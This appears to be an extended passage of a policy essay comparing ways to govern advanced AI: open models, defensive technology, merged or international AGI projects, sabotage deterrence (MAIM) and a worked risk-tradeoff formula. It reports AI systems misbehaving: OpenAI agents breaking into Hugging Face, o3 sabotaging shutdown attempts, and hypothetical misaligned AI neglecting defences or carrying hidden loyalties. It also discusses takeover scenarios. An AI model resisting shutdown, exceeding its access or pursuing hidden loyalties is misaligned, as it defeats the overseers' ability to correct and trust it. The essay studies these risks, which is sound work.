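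They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on keeping a model secret would be unprepared if it leaked. And if only a few companies' employees can examine the best models closely, nobody else can do safety research that requires that access.

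Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. Most of their recommendations, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. They put open models in a separate category, because releasing them might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. Promoting them is a reasonable risk for people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of AI's dangers, but someone who thinks it likely would probably not take that risk.

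In a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. That claim is hard to reconcile with one company making about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. They make a stronger point when they ask how far supporters of restrictions would go, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or limit researchers' travel. If supporters state no limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to demand more power each time AI improves.

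In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) makes a related argument against licensing advanced models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that nobody could use for blackmail. A government that wanted to prevent misuse would therefore let the public use only a restricted service, while company insiders kept the full model. People who wanted power would try to steal the model, or seek jobs at the company or the agency that licensed it. Howard thinks the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

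He would regulate how people use AI, especially in medicine and sensitive infrastructure, but not its development, because a model can't do harm until someone uses it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, which counts against that claim. His warning about insiders has held up better, since Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that companies in this position start to see themselves as governors of the technology. He mentions that Anthropic reversed a decision after researchers complained that it had altered a model's behaviour without telling users.

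### Buterin's defence-first programme

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. His programme, described in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), covers biological, physical, cyber and information defence.

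Buterin responded to the *AI 2027* scenario by calling for defences that "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) agrees that armour is better where it works, but replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible.

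Buterin's 2025 essay still allows for hardware controls as a last resort, which could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To keep running, every industrial-scale AI computer would need weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would cover every computer, so the bodies could not shut down one company and spare its rival. This would prevent the selective punishment that makes Plan A's remote halt dangerous, although the three bodies could still threaten everybody at once.

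### Defences in biology and computer security

A terrorist who learns from AI how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put obstacles at each step. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for known dangerous sequences and refuse it if it looks suspicious. Officials can track hazardous materials. Trusted experts can try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report where nobody stopped them.

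Other defences work after someone releases a germ. Sensors could detect a new disease sooner, while air filters and germ-killing lamps could slow its spread. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air prevents 70 per cent of those infections. Each person would then infect 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would shrink. The filters would work even if nobody had identified the germ, but someone has to install them in millions of buildings first.

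In computer security, defenders can often use the same tools as attackers. A fuzzer, for example, bombards software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Kapoor and Narayanan say fuzzers have helped defenders more than attackers, because developers know their own code and can test it before release. They also propose extending AI-assisted testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying researchers who report flaws in the systems these places use.

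Defences have to improve faster than the number of attacks grows. As an invented example, suppose three independent defences each stop half of the attempts that reach them, so one attempt in eight succeeds. If AI made attempts ten times as common, there would be 10 × 1/8 = 1.25 times as many successful attacks as before anyone built the defences. A fourth defence of the same quality would halve this to 0.625. In practice the defences may not be independent, because someone skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the others.

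### Whether open models spread power

The best open-weight models now come mostly from China. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported in September 2026 that Xiaomi had released a new model. The company claimed it scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. Its closest open rivals, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were also Chinese. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 led the index that month with 58.

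A gap in points does not convert precisely into time. Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best, but offer no measurement. Chinese companies are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, which suggests a somewhat longer lag for their open models. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, warns that the United States is falling behind on open weights while AI systems grow larger and more centralised. Americans and Europeans who want an open counterweight to their own AI companies therefore depend on Chinese firms continuing to give models away.

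They also need chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion, so one copy needs

10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 12.5,

or at least 13 chips, and in practice probably two servers of eight. A newspaper or a hospital could rent that much computing power, but few households could spend $500,000 to buy it. A company with 1.6 million H100s could run 100,000 times as many copies.

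Open models spread access to good advice much more evenly than they spread the ability to do work on a large scale. They offer some protection against a small group that relies on an AI's secret skill in hacking or strategy, if the best open model is nearly as good as the group's. Outside researchers can also search an open model for hidden loyalties. But open models do much less to stop a president from replacing the civil service with AI, or one country from outgrowing the rest, because both depend on how many copies somebody can run. A dictatorship with no AI industry could also download an open model and use it to read its citizens' messages.

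Chip controls and open models can work against each other. If governments keep chips scarce or confine them to a few licensed sites, fewer people can use an open model. If governments ban open weights but don't restrict chips, people with their own chips have fewer good models to run.

### Whether defence keeps pace

The same AI skills can help both attackers and defenders, as the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's later search for holes in its own security showed. But OpenAI had expert staff and could stop its most important work for 11 days, which a hospital could not easily do. These cases show that AI can help a rich defender find weaknesses, but we can't learn much from them about whether weaker organisations can keep up.

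Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were rough. In the internet's early years, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments tend to neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. This weakness in government makes chip controls tempting, and it could also leave the work of building resilience unfinished.

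*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, provides the best evidence on biology. In the study, 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the whole sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

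This is reassuring about what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025. But fewer than ten people finished the sequence, so the trial could have missed a large effect. It also didn't test trained biologists, who already have the practical skills novices lack. Nobody appears to have repeated it with the much stronger models of 2026.

AI itself may become the attacker. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin argued that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly rival AI could do this, but feared that a six-month lead would be too much to overcome during an intelligence explosion. He said he would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson thought a six-month gap might be fine, because a takeover would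 require physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about whether people could trust AI systems to build the defences. A misaligned AI could fund impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences, and treating any good idea the AI had missed as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that the experts would agree clearly enough for anyone to act. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example shows that somebody has to decide to build a defence even when the technology exists, though one neglected problem doesn't prove that defence always lags.

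### What frightened people might accept

If cheap attacks outpaced defences, governments could resort to harsher surveillance than early chip controls would have needed. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a fictional scenario of this kind. In late 2027, a group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model. Criminals use it to attack retailers and local governments, and nobody can recall the copies. By mid-2028, the United States, the European Union and China have banned the open publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the EU has a cyber police force with emergency powers.

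The fear has some historical support. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose such restrictions, note that terrorism with dynamite led the FBI to expand its surveillance. After an engineered pandemic that killed millions, voters might accept something close to Bostrom's freedom tags. Registering chip factories and data centres a few years earlier would have affected far fewer people than the tags would.

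Defenders of openness can reply that chip controls might not prevent the attack, because a terrorist could use a stolen model or one that people had already downloaded. The controls would restrict freedom immediately, to avoid a panic that might never come. Windows on Theory adds that Soviet spies were real in the McCarthy era, and so were terrorists when Edward Snowden worked at the National Security Agency, yet people later decided that the sacrifice of liberty had not been worth it.

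But those examples also suggest that frightened governments will overreach, which is as much a reason to prevent the attack as to resist the surveillance. The danger of a backlash seems greatest in biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic and defences take years to install. Cyberattacks, by contrast, have been common for decades, and most democracies have lived with them without agreeing to general monitoring of computers.

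### When this route would be enough, and partial versions

Open models and stronger defences leave the leading companies free to train as fast as they like, and may give them a reason to hurry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. An open release also gives every developer a better starting point.

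Doing so little to slow AI would be acceptable if the main danger were people misusing it, if AI improved gradually enough for governments to install defences, and if no cheap attack could kill millions before they were ready. It would be unacceptable if the leading systems were likely to escape human control within a few years. A government that chose openness and turned out to be wrong also could not withdraw the models whose weights had already been released.

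Some measures would keep part of the benefit without that risk. Governments could pay for public compute, which researchers, small companies and civic groups could use without asking an AI company. Existing projects are small. The British supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,448 processors roughly equal to H100s, or about 0.03 per cent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. It could run about 340 copies of a trillion-parameter model at sixteen chips each, but would need almost a year and a half to train one with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Public compute could therefore support independent audits and defensive work much sooner than it could rival the leading companies. It would also need managers whom the government could not easily dismiss, because otherwise a president could cut off his critics' access.

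Developers could publish their research but keep their weights closed, as Plan A would eventually require of new models. A terrorist with a laptop could not simply download those models, but people without chips would still depend on a provider to use them.

A developer could also give defenders a new model months before releasing its weights, so that they could find and repair flaws while attackers had only older models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release can give defenders useful time. But a six-month delay would do little for a hospital with nobody to install the repairs.

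## Compare with a single AI project and with threats of sabotage

Governments could also slow AI by merging the leading developers into one project, or by threatening to sabotage any country that came close to dominating the rest. Both ideas involve chips, even though neither starts from a rule about them. A monopoly on advanced AI is hard to enforce without controlling who has chips, and the obvious targets for sabotage are the data centres that hold them.

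### Merging the developers

People who propose a single AI project may mean quite different arrangements. In a national project, one government would direct the work itself or through a contractor. In a multinational partnership, several countries would pool their chips and researchers to build a model, and others could still compete with them. An exclusive international laboratory would also belong to several governments, but they would forbid anyone else to train comparable models without permission.

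A national project or an exclusive laboratory could slow AI because its managers would have no domestic competitor to stay ahead of. They could spend six months testing a model without losing customers. There would also be fewer chances of building a system that escaped control. If, for illustration, four companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of building one, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19 per cent. But a project in a hurry to beat China might be less careful than the companies it replaced.

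Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to expect a smaller benefit. Regulation could also reduce racing between companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead over China and therefore more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the American model, or blockading Taiwan. A president who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to stop at the crucial moment.

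The effect on power is easier to predict. A rival company has the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to publicise it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, which gives the public better AI than a monopolist would need to offer. A merger removes both this scrutiny and the pressure to sell. Since there is only one president, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could.

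Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AI development would do more harm than good because it would increase the risk of a coup or permanent dictatorship, but its note cautions against confidence either way. The note puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who put that risk at 50 per cent could accept its whole argument about coups and still prefer a single project, provided that project would go more slowly.

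### Safeguards inside a national project

An American president might be able to create a national AI project without nationalising any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act would let the president direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a leading model. It is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without Congress or the courts. If it did, the result would be a hardware restriction run by one country's executive, with no foreign inspectors.

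Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes safeguards for it. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or refuse each new training run. Technical staff as well as managers could call an emergency pause. Employees who thought a risk unacceptable could have someone else argue their case anonymously, and the process would have to end in a decision. The team estimating risks would be separate from the people managing them. The project would also prepare a plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

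These safeguards would work better against an accident than against a coup. Warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the board, the internal auditors, the risk team and chosen officials in the executive branch. An engineer who discovered that a model secretly served the president might be warning the president's staff. The board could intervene only if the president had not chosen its members for their loyalty. Forethought's note raises the question of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and its writers had seen no convincing answer.

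They do suggest making the project smaller. It could be limited to pretraining and safety tests, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Outsiders would then still have the skill and access to notice something wrong. But the government could withdraw that access later more easily than it could abolish a competitor that owns its own model.

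### A partnership without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of middle-sized powers. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A country without a leading model of its own can either depend on a foreign one, which the supplier may degrade or withdraw, or use less AI and fall behind. Seven months after the memo appeared, Washington's order to cut off foreigners from Anthropic's models showed that the danger of depending on a foreign model was real.

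The partners would have plenty of talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Chips would be harder to get. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were equal to one H100, 500,000 of them would equal about 3 per cent of the world's existing 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips would raise that share, but the memo also projects that the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028.

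This partnership would not slow AI, because it would add a competitor. It would give more governments a model that neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off, and more experts able to expose what the leaders were doing. Its effects would be almost the opposite of a merger's, with a more crowded race but more checks on power. If the partners never got close to the leading models, the race would still be more crowded, but few of those checks would materialize.

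### Who would control an exclusive laboratory

*An international project to develop AGI*, part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), sets out a draft treaty for an American-led laboratory. The series presents the work as unfinished. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without the laboratory's approval. Members would gain the right to buy chips as good as the H100, and countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Outsiders would face harsher chip controls than they do under today's export rules.

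The writer tentatively favours the plan because a monopoly could pause for months during an intelligence explosion, and because a coalition is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship. If each of the nine founders had an independent 20 per cent chance of being led by a would-be dictator, the chance that five or more would be at the same time is only about 2 per cent.

That protection depends on how the founders vote. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves this out. The treaty lets companies buy some of the 23 per cent of shares set aside for later members, but without voting rights. If companies bought 22 of those 23 percentage points and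 their shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly the two-thirds it needs to make major decisions alone. Requiring the consent of six founders would prevent this.

The laboratory would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders, perhaps with a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the decryption key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives one other point on the line. Two founders can combine their points to find the line and so the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. A more complicated curve can require six founders to cooperate. This would stop one founder from secretly starting the model from its stored files. But a data centre must reassemble the parameters to run the model, and half the laboratory's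 computing power would be in the United States, where the government could seize a running copy.

Giving several governments complete copies of the model would protect them better against being shut out. It would also give spies more places to steal it from and more leaders the means to misuse it at home.

Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could stop the data centres. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wanting an abusive halt at some point, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the nine would want one. The plan's writer doubts that the US government would accept such switches, and mentions a variant in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips. One bad leader could then do less harm, but the others would also have less power to stop a founder that had seized the project.

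Rules for how the AI behaves could matter as much as votes. The treaty would forbid making the AI loyal to any one country or person. If the founders published the full rules, outsiders could test released models against them. Auditors from several countries would still need to search the training process for hidden loyalties and examine the versions that officials used in private. An exclusive laboratory looks less dangerous than a national project if it has those audits, needs the founders' consent for major decisions, and sells to many companies. Without these safeguards, it would be close to an American monopoly with allied investors.

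### How deterrence by sabotage is meant to work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that argues against an American monopoly, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals would not sit and watch one country build superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Their reasoning has these steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that its rivals could not match, and perhaps make their nuclear missiles useless.
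2. The rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully.
3. They could attack the project while it was still vulnerable, because its data centres are hard to hide, its security is often weak and its chips come through a fragile supply chain.
4. They would therefore threaten sabotage, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if milder measures failed.
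5. Each country, expecting this, would avoid an open bid for dominance and might accept inspections to prove that it was not making one.

Under MAIM, states threaten to disable an AI project before anyone can use it, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. MAIM can also begin without a treaty, unlike the mutual destruction of compute under Plan A.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims about a project in the United States. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the project by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

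0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25, or about 25 per cent.

These are one researcher's guesses, but a policy that relied on sabotage to slow AI would need better odds than these, because the other outcomes include an unrestrained race and a war.

### What rivals would have to see

A threat works only if the country making it can tell when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose treating an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, as the sign. Only spies or inspectors could find out how much of a rival's research was automated. Delaney adds that a government could expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

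According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the basic requirement for threats of sabotage is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it leads to smarter-than-human AI. David Abecassis, a critic, doubted that recursion would qualify, since it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier limit if necessary. Davidson's rough estimate of 15 days in 2033, if Plan A collapsed, is closer to Abecassis's.

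Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments could watch them and would have an alternative to missiles. But criminals could use the same weaknesses to steal a model, and someone planning a coup could use them to give a model a hidden loyalty.

### False alarms and the danger of war

Poor intelligence could also lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting a dangerous project in a given year. Its opponent's spies would detect 90 per cent of such projects, but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. False alarms would then make up

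(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 68 per cent

of all alarms. A leader who waited for certainty might be too late, and one who struck at every alarm would usually be wrong.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised this danger of premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, which would frighten rivals even if nobody had heard of MAIM. They argue that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and verification would make those rivals less likely to panic. This is a good defence of talks and verification but a weaker one of threats, because governments that prepare to sabotage one another, and persuade the public that doing so is legitimate, may become quicker to attack.

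Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks a trigger as clear as a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack on a power grid is a single, deliberate act, whereas an AI company doing ordinary research could cross a rival's limit without knowing where it was.

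Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter a determined government. It would lose its project by stopping, and an attack would take no more than that, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even this government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Sabotage might therefore delay a determined government without deterring it, in which case the slowdown would depend on actual attacks.

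### Why the threat would not protect citizens

A foreign government has a strong reason to stop a rival from dominating the world but little reason to stop it from oppressing its own people. A US president could fill the civil service with obedient AI, or read every citizen's messages, without threatening China's survival. Two dictatorships could maintain a stable balance of sabotage for decades. Threats from abroad might even help a ruler at home. Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role in AI development if China starts attacking it, and that would probably lead to more secrecy.

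MAIM would still reduce the risk of one dystopia, lasting totalitarianism. It would keep at least two great powers in existence, which would make a single world government less likely. Caplan thought lasting totalitarianism was far more probable under one government than in a divided world. A would-be dictator who needed superintelligence to take over his own country would also face the threat of sabotage, because China could not count on him to stop there.

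### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Talks between the two governments could make false alarms less dangerous. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to hold the next exchange no later than November. Neither version limits chips, training or research. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start or define which incidents it would cover.

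In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the AI dialogue existed and that the United States and China were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release. He announced no agreed limits, and did not say in the quoted remarks whether the November exchange had taken place.

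A working channel could still be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments could use it if an autonomous AI agent broke into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, and a similar break-in at a Chinese ministry could look like an American attack. Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow.

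### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that such talks should never lead to limits on AI. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party ignores it, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count. According to a note, Claude wrote most of the section containing this claim, and the authors edited it. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent, and to develop its own AI as quickly as possible.

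They are right that the two legal systems would give unequal protection against cheating. But they say computing power can't be inspected or capped, while also asking for strict controls on it, including on chips already sold. To enforce those controls, officials would have to know where the chips were and who was using them, which is much of what treaty inspectors would need to know. The main difference is that nobody would inspect American projects.

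If the strategy succeeded, the United States would have a large lead over every country that might resist it. Dodge and Hochberg do not propose any limit on who inside the United States could use that lead, though some of their own evidence suggests one is needed. They say a single company can now hack on a larger scale than states can, and that Anthropic chose a privileged group of defenders to receive its model. They also cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. Maximum speed would leave less time to audit such systems for misalignment or hidden loyalties. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, it could also provoke the sabotage it was meant to outpace.

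The strategy would reduce the risk of a dystopia imposed by Beijing but increase the risk of one that begins in Washington. People who trust American institutions to restrain whoever holds the lead will be more willing to accept that tradeoff than people who share Schneider-Joseph's view that democracies are backsliding.

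## Put the risks on one scale: a worked comparison

Most of the measures discussed so far lower the risk of one kind of disaster but raise the risk of another. Five numbers are enough to compare these risks roughly. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of extinction or AI takeover without a measure, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance with it. Let *d*<sub>0</sub> and *d*<sub>1</sub> be the chances of dystopia in the same two cases. Finally, let *w* be how bad a dystopia is relative to extinction, so someone who thinks dystopia is three times as bad sets *w* at 3.

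The expected harm is *p*<sub>0</sub> + *w* × *d*<sub>0</sub> without the measure and *p*<sub>1</sub> + *w* × *d*<sub>1</sub> with it. The measure is therefore worth having if

*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *w* × (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>).

This treats the outcomes as exclusive, so a future in which people survive under machines they can't overrule counts only as a takeover.

### The break-even point

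Suppose that a measure would cut the risk of extinction or takeover from 25 to 10 per cent, and that the risk of dystopia without it is 10 per cent. These figures are invented, though 10 per cent is near the top of the defensible range for deliberate, lasting dictatorship. The measure stops being worth having when *d*<sub>1</sub> reaches 10% + 15% ÷ *w*:

| How bad dystopia is relative to extinction (*w*) | Highest acceptable risk of dystopia with the measure |
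|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 11.5% |

A measure that prevents extinction also leaves more futures in which a dictatorship could arise. Without the measure, 75 per cent of futures escape takeover and 10 per cent are dystopias, so dystopias make up about 13 per cent of the futures that escape. At the same share, *d*<sub>1</sub> would be 12 per cent even if no official ever abused the controls. Someone who set *w* above 7.5 would then reject the measure, because they would consider extinction better than survival with a 13 per cent risk of dystopia. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd would need a lower *w*.

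The formula leaves out war, smaller disasters and the harm from delay. Alexander points out that a long delay leaves people exposed to engineered pandemics, which the formula could include as a fixed amount of harm. If that harm were as bad as two percentage points of extinction risk, the highest acceptable risk of dystopia would fall from 25 to 23 per cent at *w* = 1, and from 15 to about 14 per cent at *w* = 3.

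### How a small yearly risk adds up

Controls that last for years give officials many chances to abuse them. If there is a chance *q* each year that someone takes over the controls and makes their rule permanent, the chance that this happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* uses the same arithmetic to convert forecasts of disaster by 2100 into yearly risks.

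| Chance of permanent capture each year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 3% | 26% | 60% |

In the worked case, a ten-year measure could add at most 15 percentage points of dystopia risk at *w* = 1, or 5 points at *w* = 3. That allows a yearly risk of about 1.6 or 0.5 per cent, respectively. A thirty-year halt with the same benefit would have to keep the yearly risk to about 0.5 or 0.2 per cent.

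This comparison counts only permanent capture. If someone seized the controls in 3 per cent of years but courts or voters took them back three times out of four, the yearly risk of permanent capture would be 0.75 per cent, or about 7 per cent over ten years. Safeguards that make abuse easier to reverse can therefore matter as much as those that prevent it. The actual risk would vary from year to year, since it depends heavily on who is in office.

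### If a measure makes dystopia less likely

Plan A argues that it would lower the risk of dystopia, mainly because companies would publish their research and more of them would have leading models. Each country would also regulate its own companies under the plan, so there would be no global regulator for a dictator to capture. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo ranks concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, just below loss of control.

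Suppose the paper is right and the measure in the worked case cuts the risk of dystopia from 10 to 5 per cent. The total benefit is then 15 + 5*w* points, which is 20 at *w* = 1 and 30 at *w* = 3. The more someone feared dystopia, the more they would want the measure, and it would be worth having even if it did nothing to prevent a takeover.

The argument is plausible because the two dangers share causes. Hadshar notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the people controlling AI do so. A slower pace might therefore reduce both risks. But nobody has tested Plan A, and its effect on dystopia depends on governments keeping the duty to publish and the limits on surveillance. Schneider-Joseph expects severe controls to make dystopia more likely. His estimates could match Plan A's on every other number, including a high *w*, and still lead to the opposite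 conclusion.

### Estimates by Plan A's authors

Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, compared it with several alternatives. Under Plan B, the United States would sabotage China's AI projects to gain time for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading company would spend some of its lead on safety. Plan C+ would add American regulation, and Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates for each plan if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Subtraction gives the first and third columns of figures:

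| Plan | AI takeover | Great future | Neither | Great futures as a share of those without takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 28% | 42% | 30% | 58% |
| B, sabotage | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 55% | 25% | 20% | 56% |
| C, slowdown by the leading company | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| D, race | 75% | 10% | 15% | 40% |

The "neither" column is roughly an upper limit on the probability of dystopia, because it also includes wars and merely disappointing futures. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce takeover by 47 points and increase "neither" by 15. If every "neither" future were a dystopia, Plan A would still be better for any *w* below 47 ÷ 15, or about 3.1. The assumption least favourable to Plan A is that all 30 of its "neither" points are dystopias and none of Plan D's are. Plan A would then be better only if *w* were below 47 ÷ 30, or about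 1.6.

Plan A and Plan C+ are closer. Plan A's takeover risk is 27 points lower, so on the same unfavourable assumption it would lose to Plan C+ at *w* = 1. The share of takeover-free futures that are great is also almost the same under both plans. On Lifland's figures, most of the benefit of adding the treaty to domestic regulation is protection against takeover.

Lifland, who helped write Plan A, says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. His co-authors disagree with one another, especially about the less cautious plans. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, puts the risk of takeover at about 20 per cent under Plan C and 45 per cent under Plan D, while Kokotajlo puts it at about 70 and 90 per cent. For Plan A, the authors' individual estimates range from 19 to 30 per cent. Kokotajlo's figure of roughly 15 per cent for total catastrophe under Plan A is below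 that range, perhaps because he assumed governments would carry out the plan well.

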